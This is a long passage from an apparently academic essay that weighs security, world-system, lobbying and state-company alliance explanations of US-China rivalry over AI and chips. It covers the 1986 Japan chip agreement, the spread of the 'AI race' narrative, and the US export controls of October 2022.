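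However, profit alone does not explain the invitations. The United States helped create its strongest competitor in memory chips because it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union, as a realist would expect. Sharma's examples of technology leaving the core raise the same difficulty. In 2015 IBM agreed to open its chip technology to Chinese partners and got better access to the Chinese market. In 2016 AMD, another American chip designer, made a licensing deal with a Chinese consortium. The deal alarmed AMD's competitor Intel, as well as people in Congress and the Pentagon.

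Sharma adopts the economist Arghiri Emmanuel's idea that companies will transfer technology to almost anyone if it is profitable, while rivalry between states hinders such transfers. This is close to Skocpol's two logics. Sharma concedes that the American restrictions are "disastrous for both sides" by the logic of capital.

The forecast has also been only partly right so far. China still cannot match TSMC's most advanced factories, but its toolmakers have taken sales from foreign competitors. DeepSeek's models also came close to the leading American ones in early 2025, despite the limits on its chips.

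World-system scholars disagree about where to rank China as it grows stronger. Sharma still places it in the semi-periphery. Lyu (2026), in *Revisiting World-Systems Theory in the Age of Dual-Core Competition*, describes a world economy with two competing but unequal cores, because the United States keeps its advantages in finance, security institutions and standard-setting. Lyu reads American tariffs and technology controls as one long effort to manage a loss of position, which would explain why they outlast changes of president.

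Lyu adds that poorer countries have more bargaining power when two powers compete for their support, but expects the gains to fade where their technology still depends on standards and capital from the core. For example, a country might attract data centres from both sides and still have to run them on chips that Washington can withhold.

China would mostly be trying to get into other countries' monopolies if it were semi-peripheral, and defending its own if it were a second core. Beijing's limits on rare earths look more like the defense of a monopoly.

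### AI investment and the end of a cycle

In *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994), Giovanni Arrighi, an Italian scholar of capitalism, extended the theory by dividing the history of capitalism into long cycles, each under one leading power, including the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. In the first phase, material expansion, investors put their money into production and trade. As competitors catch up and profits fall, investors in the leading country turn to lending and speculation. Arrighi called this second phase financial expansion and saw it as a sign that the leading power's dominance was nearing its end.

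Britain is the clearest example. It dominated textiles, iron and machinery in the mid-nineteenth century. As German and American manufacturers caught up, British investors put more of their money into financial services, foreign loans and the colonies. London remained the world's financial centre long after British industry had lost its lead.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) argues that the AI boom belongs to the declining phase of American power. He notes that finance's share of American corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006. In his view, investors have put large sums into AI because older industries no longer offer good enough returns.

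Timcke doubts that AI will restore those returns, for a reason he takes from Marx. Marx held that only labour creates new value, and he defined the rate of profit as

r = s / (c + v)

The rate of profit is s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, or what workers produce beyond the value of their wages, c is spending on machinery, buildings and materials, and v is spending on wages. If s, c and v are all 50, the rate is 50 per cent. If competition forces companies to raise c to 450 while s and v stay the same, the rate falls to 10 per cent.

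Frontier AI looks like an extreme case, because chips, buildings and electricity cost much more than staff. Timcke cites estimates of about $5 million to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, about $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and between $500 million and $1 billion for later models. He acknowledges that developers do not publish the audited accounts needed to measure c and v properly.

Most economists reject the premise that only labour creates value, but a weaker version of the argument does not need it. A company that spends billions before its first sale has to charge high prices afterwards, and competition may push those prices down. So far, revenue has grown faster than this version would suggest, although revenue is not profit. In Timcke's older figures, Anthropic has yearly revenue of $5 billion and a valuation of $61 billion. In his figures for mid-2026, it has revenue of $47 billion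 and a valuation of about $965 billion. The valuation has therefore risen from about 12 times yearly revenue to about 20 times, so investors are betting more heavily on the future.

Data centres fit Arrighi's scheme awkwardly, because they are physical means of production, and Arrighi associated investment in those with the first phase. Timcke accepts that AI investment mixes the two phases. He does not think China will soon take over from the United States, because low wages limit what Chinese consumers can buy and Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips. Instead, he expects a long period of instability without a clear leader.

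A shortage of good investments could explain why so much money went into AI, but not why Washington would keep American chipmakers out of a large market just when investors need the revenue. Timcke attributes the export controls to the way leading powers behave in decline. Britain once tried to stop exports of its industrial technology, and the United States industrialised anyway. But Grieco's formula for relative gains would also predict that a government would give up sales to hold back a challenger.

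### When American companies stopped defending China

Hung (2022) argues in *Clash of Empires* that relations between the United States and China soured because Chinese companies, with help from their government, began to take business from American ones after 2010, and the American companies stopped lobbying for Beijing. He considers ideology a poor explanation, since the same differences existed in the 1990s and 2000s, when the two economies were growing together.

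The evidence starts in 1993, when President Clinton made China's low-tariff access to the American market conditional on progress in human rights. Chinese leaders offered selected American companies business opportunities in China, and those companies lobbied against the conditions. AT&T, for instance, hoped for a large role in the Chinese telephone market. Clinton dropped the conditions in 1994. According to Medeiros and Trebat's summary of Hung's findings, Boeing, General Motors and Walmart also had reasons to keep trade with China flowing. Trade unions, steelmakers and defence hawks wanted a tougher policy throughout these years, but the big exporters and investors held them back.

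Later the companies had less business in China to defend. AT&T lost out to local firms. Caterpillar, which had dominated the Chinese market for construction machinery, lost sales to Chinese competitors and reversed its position on American bills against Chinese currency policy. In 2010 nineteen business groups and companies complained to the White House that new Chinese rules were an immediate danger to American business. By 2019 companies as different as Oracle, Eli Lilly and Morgan Stanley were lobbying Congress about intellectual property and access to the Chinese market. Hung also contrasts big business's tepid reaction to President Trump's tariffs with its energetic campaign in the 1990s.

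The change in lobbying is good evidence that companies had protected relations with China and then stopped, but weaker evidence that they caused the hostility. Defence hawks had argued for containing China since at least the mid-1990s, for their own reasons, and they made headway once companies stopped opposing them. Commercial interests would then explain the timing of the change in American policy, and fear of China would explain much of the new policy's content.

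The companies' complaints do not naturally lead to a chip ban either, because companies that want China to respect their patents and open its market hope to sell more there. The chip industry also kept speaking out, with its trade association warning about lost sales in China.

Medeiros and Trebat use Hung's work to criticize security explanations for "excessive state-centricity". They reject Krasner's picture of officials who pursue a national interest against the wishes of companies. They argue that corporations and rich individuals pay for the think tanks, foundations and discussion groups where people decide what counts as a threat to national security, and that anyone whose opinions conflict with the core interests of big business has no part in the decision. If so, companies could shape policy without lobbying for any particular measure.

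Medeiros and Trebat's main example is Huawei. They cite an estimate that competition from Huawei cut the profit margins of companies such as Cisco by 10 to 20 percentage points, and a study for the European Commission found that Huawei underbid competitors by up to 70 per cent. Western equipment makers therefore had good commercial reasons to want Huawei out of the American market. But Huawei was also a major customer of American chip companies, which lost its business when the US government restricted sales. Medeiros and Trebat do not trace any particular measure from a donor through a think tank to an official, so their claim about where threats come from remains a plausible hypothesis.

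### Japan and the chip agreement of 1986

Japan is the best comparison for this account because it was both a commercial competitor of the United States and an ally that relied on it for defence. The United States still acted against Japan's chipmakers, so fear of attack cannot have been its only reason for acting against foreign industries.

Japanese companies raised their share of the world market for DRAM, a standard type of memory chip, from about 30 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1986. Sharma attributes much of this success to larger scale and steady improvements on the factory floor. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby that leading American chipmakers founded in 1977, demanded punitive measures. Business leaders and foreign policy experts blamed Japan's gains on espionage and unfair cooperation between its companies and government, much as they later did with China.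 Washington's threat of sanctions then led to the 1986 agreement, which limited Japanese exports and guaranteed foreign producers a share of the Japanese market.

Wallerstein would expect all this. American companies lost control of a profitable industry, and their government used its power over an ally to recover some of the income.

The state-centric reply is that Washington pressed Japan to buy more foreign chips but has stopped China from buying the best ones. A government that cared only about its companies' sales would have sought a guaranteed share of China's market too. Defence officials were also uneasy about Japan. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips, and the Pentagon later paid about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. The warning came after the agreement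 with Japan, so it does not show that military concerns produced the agreement, but it makes the episode look less purely commercial.

World-system scholars can explain the different demands in two ways. One is that the United States had little left to withhold from Japan, whose companies already knew how to make excellent memory chips. American companies filed many intellectual property lawsuits to keep technology from them, mostly without success. The United States and its allies still led China in chip design and chipmaking machines, so withholding technology could work. Medeiros and Trebat offer the other explanation: Japan depended on American protection and had to accept American terms, while China has its own military power and can refuse them.

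The explanation from military dependence concedes much to the security explanation, because it makes China's armed forces part of the reason for the policy. The explanation from technological leads is more promising for the world-system account, and it can be tested against other industries. If it is right, we would expect Washington to seek market access or limits on exports where Chinese companies already lead, and to deny technology where they lag, whether or not the goods have military uses.

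The agreement did not determine who would earn the profits. By 1993 Japan had lost its dominance, but South Korean companies were taking much of the memory business while American ones regained the high end of the industry. The episode is still strong evidence that losing market share can be enough to make Washington coerce a friendly government, but that motive does not by itself explain why Washington would block profitable sales to China.

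### The problem with relative autonomy

Marxists usually explain such refusals by relative autonomy, the view that a state overrides particular firms for the sake of long-run profit. Krasner found this view hard to rule out. It is reasonable, because each company looks after its own sales, often in the short term, and one may sell a foreign competitor the means to ruin the whole industry. A government that stopped the sale would be acting against that company but in the interest of the others.

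A weakness of the idea is that it can fit almost any decision. If a ban raises companies' profits, its supporters can say that the state served those companies. If the ban lowers their profits, supporters can say that the state used its autonomy for the sake of capitalism as a whole. If officials later lift the ban, supporters can say that the companies got their way.

Medeiros and Trebat's explanations may each be correct, but together they leave very little that could prove their account wrong. They hold that nobody who opposes the core interests of big business helps to define national security, but they also call export controls and the boycott of Huawei clear examples of the state's relative autonomy. They explain the tariffs on Chinese goods, which much of big business would like to drop, by the demands of workers and weaker industries.

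Supporters of the world-system account could make it easier to test by saying in advance whose profits a policy is supposed to protect, and for how long. They would have to name a fraction of capital, meaning a group of firms with a common interest that other firms do not share. They might predict, for example, that a chip ban will protect American model developers from Chinese competition for ten years while reducing Nvidia's profits. If the developers opposed the ban, or if officials never considered their profits, that would be evidence against the prediction.

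Official records could weaken the account even more if they showed that officials expected a ban to speed up China's own chip industry and make American companies lose their lead, but kept it anyway because they feared the Chinese military in the meantime. Relative autonomy could not explain that decision, because the officials would have knowingly given up long-run profits as well as Nvidia's profits over the next few quarters.

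It also matters which products the United States controls, and how tightly. If it restricted a cheap radar component as tightly as its most lucrative AI chip, and let China buy lucrative technology with no military value, its controls would be based on security.

Washington's treatment of its allies is another test of the account. Washington already tolerates near-monopolies in Taiwan and the Netherlands, although Sharma would answer that these countries are junior partners and that American companies keep the most profitable design work. Sharma would find it much harder to explain a case in which an ally took over that work too and Washington accepted the loss because it trusted the ally. The agreement with Japan suggests that Washington would not accept such a loss.

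Hung's version is the easiest to test because it depends on timing. He would have to explain any new control that officials imposed while the American companies it hurt were still earning well in China and lobbying hard to stay there. The strongest support for his version would be a control that officials dropped after those companies objected, even though the officials had not changed their beliefs about China's military.

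## Accounts based on corporate lobbying and on alliances of states and firms

The exporters Hung describes influenced American policy by defending good relations with China, and later by no longer doing so. The lobbying account holds that particular technology companies pushed in the opposite direction by spreading the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them must win. They spread it because it helps them get government contracts and avoid regulation. This account does not depend on a theory of capitalism, since a few companies with good access to officials would be enough to explain the policy. With different lobbyists, Washington might have chosen a different one.

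In the alliance account, companies are also near the centre of the rivalry. States and companies now need each other, on this account, so neither security nor profit comes first. The explanation does not depend on companies having had to persuade officials.

### How the race narrative spread

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a detailed history of the narrative. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a working paper dated 28 April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

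In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology companies and defence contractors noticed immediately. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

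In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was trying to win over the Chinese government and went jogging around Tiananmen Square. In 2018 senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors.

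*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018. The paper reviews 62 academic publications on the subject, along with major policy documents, and finds that officials and policy commentators did much to turn AI into a security issue, mainly because the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes. Many critics add that technology companies and defence contractors benefit from the idea of an AI cold war, though some accept that people who use the phrase sincerely believe in it.

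The review by He and Heeks is a good guide to what scholars think, but it can't show what caused American policy. Some of the criticism is also tentative. For example, in one study they cite, the claim that some people talk of an AI cold war "to disrupt new regulation" appears only as a question.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains the stronger claim that the race between the two countries began as a fiction and that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Either way, an American developer that wants to overtake its American competitors has a reason to describe its race against them as the country's race against its rival.

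### Contracts, regulation and campaign money

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry's power, argues that the idea of an arms race with China helps AI companies win support from their own government and from others that fear being left behind. It also argues that the idea lets these companies describe demands for accountability as a threat to the nation and makes them look too important to fail. In an earlier analysis, the institute identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the idea's loudest supporters.

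The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI both pressed for more spending to counter China. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

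Companies have used the narrative even more widely to oppose regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, it was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Opponents also used it in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

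In 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and notes that Google also wrote of a global competition in AI. OpenAI used the threat from China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. The copyright request is the clearest sign of a commercial motive, because American developers would have wanted free training data even if China had no AI industry.

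The companies have also started to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Transformer put the group's funds at over $100 million in 2026. The group supports candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority. Meta has launched two super PACs of its own.

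These sums show how much companies care about AI policy, but not whether the money changes what politicians believe about China. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund, although they do not all want the same China policy.

### Whether lobbying changed officials' minds

Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, says policymakers start out in favour of regulating AI, but begin to say "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China.

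*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses warned against a Chinese approach to regulation and linked lightly regulated AI with American values, and that several senators then made the same connection.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Andreessen has a reason to exaggerate how persuasive he is, and a senator who agreed with a witness in 2023 might already have feared China for years. Responsible Statecraft also quotes Hashim, who says that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". But Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote the study behind its article, so his opinion is not independent support for that article.

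The SB 1047 campaign is inconclusive too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but its opponents had also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and the veto alone does not show which argument mattered.

AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws lessons from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Tobacco lawsuits uncovered internal documents showing that executives knew smoking was dangerous while they publicly denied it. The lobbying account has no evidence this strong. The closest is the intelligence official's opinion of Altman's story, which concerns one man's requests for money.

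### Whether the fear has other sources

A belief can be true even if a company profits from it. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, describes a report in which OpenAI said that people in China had used its models in apparent attempts to influence American arguments about AI. That finding suits OpenAI, which wants to build data centres despite local opposition. But it may still be correct, and OpenAI is better placed than most to know how people use its models.

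Supporters of the lobbying account can accept this point, because they are trying to explain why officials hear one claim so often. Companies have little reason to pay to advertise facts that do not help them, such as both countries' interest in preventing accidents. And if a company would warn about China whether or not China was catching up, its warning gives officials no information. They would have to check it against intelligence reports or tests of Chinese models.

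Lobbyists also combine claims that are better assessed separately. There is good evidence that China's armed forces want to use AI in war. There is less evidence that China's leaders are racing to build AGI, and Chan testified to Congress that they are more focused on several other AI races. Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that a safety test in California would help China. Lobbyists benefit when officials who reasonably worry about China's armed forces conclude that it would.

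The narrative could also become true because people believe it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States not to provoke it into doing so. Some scholars whom He and Heeks review say the Chinese government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments and companies, partly in response to what Americans say and do. If China did start to race, this would not show that the original warnings had been right.

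A more serious difficulty is that officials had other reasons to fear China. Pearson and colleagues show that American officials turned against Chinese takeovers of chip companies in 2016, before most of the lobbying over AI. The 2017 National Security Strategy named China and Russia as the main threats to the United States and rejected the hope that trade would turn them into partners. In 2019 it was the defence secretary, Mark Esper, who asked technology companies to work with the military.

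Officials have also given security reasons. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a committee hearing at which the chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that AI was already changing how the United States fights wars. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China. If these officials had used China only as a public excuse, they would have had little reason to keep raising it in private.

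Proponents of these accounts reply that many officials learned about AI from people close to the industry. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which included many industry insiders. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, most of Washington's think tanks now share the view that the winner of the competition takes everything.

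Transformer traces the export controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Members of the group had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and in the White House science office. Matheny had also worked for Schmidt's commission. The think tank received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

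This history supports the idea that a small network influenced what officials feared, but it fits the lobbying account poorly. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford, and the foundation's stated aim was to prevent catastrophes. People with such fears are not commercial lobbyists just because a company shares them. The controls also came a month before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass product, so frontier developers had much less revenue to protect at the time.

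The last difficulty is that companies use the same narrative of a race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to help the United States beat China, while Nvidia thinks the United States will win by selling chips. If both can appeal to the race, the race alone cannot explain which company's preferred policy the government adopts.

The lobbying account can explain this fairly well, because it concerns particular companies and implies that each will attach its own requests to the same fear. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But this reply limits the account, which works best where most of the industry agrees, as on lighter regulation, more public spending and faster construction of data centres.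 On chip exports, where companies disagree, it has to be combined with an account of who has access to officials or of what officials believe.

### State platform capitalism

Companies could not have profited so much from the race narrative unless officials had also wanted something from them. In the alliance account, officials support AI companies because powerful companies let a government act where its own laws and agencies do not reach.

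Rolf and Schindler (2025), in *State Platform Capitalism*, develop the idea for platforms, companies such as Amazon, Google and Alibaba that run the digital systems through which other people and businesses deal with one another, and so set many of the rules. They use the term "state platform capitalism" for a kind of competition in which states and platform companies cooperate to control the hardware and software that the world economy runs on, and to use them as weapons if necessary.

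Rolf and Schindler trace this arrangement to the financial crisis of 2008. Governments spent heavily to rescue banks and restart growth, and many continued to intervene in their economies. With interest rates low and few good investments elsewhere, investors tolerated years of losses from technology companies that were gathering users. By 2020 Facebook, Google and Amazon together made $90 billion in profit. The Chinese government had obstructed American platforms in China, which gave Chinese companies room to grow before they expanded abroad.

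A government could protect its companies from foreign regulators, subsidise them and give them contracts. In return, the companies could give their government influence over people and businesses in other countries. This is close to Wallerstein's view that companies need states, but Rolf and Schindler put more weight on what states gain.

One of their examples is LOGINK, a Chinese system that shares shipping data among ports, shippers and officials. Staff of a congressional commission warned in 2022 that Beijing could use the data to target economic pressure or block an enemy's trade, though they did not allege that it had done either. Much as Waltz would expect, the staff feared what China could do from its position in the network, but a commercial logistics service had created that position.

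TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is another example. A 2024 law required its parent company, ByteDance, to sell its stake or lose the American market. Legislators worried about Americans' data and the company's links to the Chinese Communist Party, and the law was also likely to protect Meta and Google from a strong competitor. Because the law served both security and profit, it isn't evidence that either mattered more.

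Many of Rolf and Schindler's examples have this problem. The two focus on digital currencies, smart cities, technical standards and cybersecurity, and choose cases that show cooperation. They acknowledge conflicts between companies and their home states but call these conflicts "closer to footnotes than headlines".

### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman also explain how a commercial network becomes useful to a government. In the 2019 article that made the term "weaponised interdependence" well known, they argued that international networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because new users want to join the system that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

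Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, both to gather intelligence and to impose sanctions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payments for its oil.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, describes how Farrell and Newman apply the argument to the internet. They argue that so much of the world's information passed through the United States that its government could watch other countries through American networks. It therefore preferred to leave the internet in private hands and exploit it rather than regulate it with other states. Reis infers that governments with leading AI companies will also be reluctant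 to restrain them.

In AI, the hubs include Nvidia, through its chips, and the large cloud companies. These companies built their positions to make money, and the US government gained power from those positions because it has jurisdiction over the companies. The commercial explanation therefore accounts for why the hubs exist, and the state-centric one, which is based on security, accounts for why governments use them against rivals.

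However, the partners' interests stay aligned only while the hub is growing. Every new foreign customer brings Nvidia revenue and gives Washington another buyer it could cut off. When Washington cuts a buyer off, Nvidia loses the sale, and other buyers have a reason to look for a supplier whose government cannot do the same. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts when a government will be able to coerce, but not how much business it will ask its own companies to give up.

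### Rival groups of companies

Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* (2026) gives disagreements between companies a larger role. According to a review in Public Seminar, Srnicek distinguishes companies by how they hope to profit from AI. Amazon earns money from anyone who needs its data centres, which he calls an infrastructure strategy. OpenAI follows a frontier strategy and tries to attract a mass audience with the most capable general models. Google follows a conglomerate strategy and builds AI tools for particular industries.

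American technology companies once shared a preference for free trade and the free movement of data. Srnicek argues that AI changed this by making them depend on land, water, electricity and minerals, which they can get on the necessary scale only with a government's help. But they disagree about foreign policy. Infrastructure sellers such as Nvidia and Amazon want open markets and calm diplomacy, while many newer companies, including OpenAI and Palantir, have more to gain from a nationalist policy. Srnicek attributes the reversals in American chip policy to these groups' competition for the government's support.

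Phenomenal World (2025) describes a similar shift, in which Washington's agreement to put security before the sale of important technology to rivals began to break down as technology businesses looked for markets abroad.

Srnicek's explanation is more precise than one that treats big technology companies as a single interest. But he may be inferring who had influence from the policy outcome, since a tighter control can count as a victory for the frontier companies and a looser one as a victory for Nvidia. His explanation would be more convincing if policy moved in one group's favour after that group gained access to officials, and officials' view of China's military had not changed in the meantime.

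According to Srnicek, the Chinese government has been more willing to discipline its partners. From late 2020 it fined technology companies, blocked mergers and stopped the $34 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company. Public Seminar takes from Srnicek's book the idea that the bond between technology companies and the state is a "fragile and transient compact", while Rolf and Schindler describe a much more settled relationship.

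### Four ways to gain or lose power

In the conference paper *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort these relationships by whether a state or a company is acting and whether its action increases or reduces the other's power. They define power as the ability of one to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. The table gives their main example of each combination.

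| Relationship | Example from Singh and Reuel |
|---|---|
| A state strengthens companies | The Trump administration removed AI rules and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029 |
| A state weakens companies | European Union law lets regulators fine the largest online platforms up to 6 per cent of yearly turnover |
| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek censors answers on sensitive subjects, and Chinese authorities use its models in public services and surveillance |
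| A company weakens a state | Meta's platforms carried Russian propaganda during the American election of 2016, and spread dissent in Russia until Moscow banned them in 2022 |

The scheme shows that states and technology companies are not always opponents. But Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power anyone gains or loses, and that they often cannot tell whether a company intended the effect. They also leave out later countermoves. A company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but officials may come to depend on the company.

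The scheme is also hard to apply when companies' interests differ. Singh and Reuel list export controls among the ways states weaken companies. The AI Now Institute counts the same controls among the measures that favour dominant AI firms, but calls them a double-edged sword because Nvidia and Oracle lose business because of them. Both descriptions can be right, because chip sellers and model developers have different interests.

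### When the partners disagree

The alliance account gives a reasonable answer to whether the rivalry would exist if firms had no stake in it. Governments might still compete over military software, but they would have no global cloud networks to control and far fewer powerful models to fear. The account is less helpful on whether states set their own aims. States and firms may both be necessary to the alliance, but nobody can tell which of them is in charge until they want different things.

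Open disputes between governments and companies are better evidence of who is in charge than many examples of cooperation. Rolf and Schindler might answer that serious conflicts are too rare to matter much, but conflict would also be rare if one partner dominated. Companies that expect to lose may not bother to fight the government, and officials who expect a damaging fight with companies may never propose a restriction. The rarity of open disputes is therefore compatible with an equal alliance, a dominant state or dominant companies.

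Reis quotes Waltz's idea that the powerful affect others more than others affect them. By that standard, the balance of power between the state and firms differs from one issue to another, as it did in Krasner's cases. Washington can refuse Nvidia a licence, but it needs companies to build better models and more data centres. OpenAI has threatened to move abroad if Washington does not support it enough, according to the AI Now Institute. But moving would not free it from rules that apply to advanced American chips around the world.

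If neither partner dominates, their disputes should often end in bargains. A government that blocks a chip company's sales in China would help it sell elsewhere, or would allow some sales in China on terms that serve the government's purposes. Nvidia already encourages other countries to build what it calls "sovereign AI", including domestic data centres that would need many chips, and Phenomenal World reports that the Trump administration has made exporting American AI technology a priority. This export promotion would support the alliance account if officials offered it in return for the company's losses in China. If they imposed the losses and offered nothing in return, security would have come first.

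## Chip export controls from 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China, and it kept tightening the limits until it left office in January 2025. Because the rules reduced some large companies' sales, the rules are a good case for comparing security and commercial explanations of the rivalry.

If states compete mainly for security, officials should have aimed the controls at the technology that would add most to China's military or overall strength, and kept them in place when American companies complained. The world-system account predicts that officials would defend an industry that American companies dominate against a Chinese challenger, and accept losses at some companies for the sake of the industry's later profits. The lobbying account predicts rules that favour the companies with the best access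 to officials. The alliance account predicts that companies that lost business in China would get something in return.

A ban that hurts Nvidia fits both the state-centric and the world-system predictions. Distinguishing between them requires evidence about which products officials chose to control, who proposed the controls and what those people expected to happen.

### The rule of October 2022

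In August 2022 US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. The news became public on 1 September. It caused confusion until the full rule appeared on 7 October, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rule by military and human rights concerns, not by American companies' profits. The bureau argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to watch its own citizens.

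A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 5,120, so it would need a licence if its transfer rate were 600 gigabytes per second, but not if it were 400.

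The condition on data transfer makes sense if the aim is to slow the training of large AI models, because developers train them on many chips at once, and those chips must constantly exchange results. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number used for GPT-4 at about 25,000. However, the buyer's identity and plans did not affect whether a chip needed a licence. A hospital in Shanghai needed one for the same chips as a missile laboratory, and the bureau would normally refuse both.

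The rule also restricted chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The bureau extended its authority over goods made abroad with American technology for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres, universities and AI companies such as SenseTime. It had linked four of the 28 to supercomputers that it believed China used in nuclear weapons work.

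Officials limited the commercial damage where they saw little risk. Most foreign companies could keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies could get chipmaking equipment case by case.

The October rule was a regulation that Congress did not vote on, although Medeiros and Trebat describe it as legislation that Biden signed. Krasner's findings imply that the lack of a congressional vote left officials freer to act against companies' wishes.

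Three weeks before the rule appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). In terms of Grieco's formula, officials were putting more weight on the gap between American and Chinese gains.

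Sullivan called computing a source of economic growth as well as a driver of military modernisation, and praised the new CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. But he gave a military example of what export controls could achieve, saying that controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. The speech is consistent with the rule's stated reasons, but a government that wanted to preserve a profitable lead for its companies could have announced the same aim.

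### Who designed the controls

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives a detailed history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The first Trump administration had tried to cut off Huawei in 2019, but companies kept selling to it on the grounds that their goods were not shipped from the United States. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign-direct-product rule. Chris McGuire, who then led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told The Wire China that this gave analysts the idea for the later controls. The United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and had now shown that it had the legal tools to use it.

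The commission, which recommended export controls in 2021, included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Nvidia or the large makers of chipmaking machines. Jason Matheny was then running the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports in favour of tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 all four and McGuire had joined the Biden administration.

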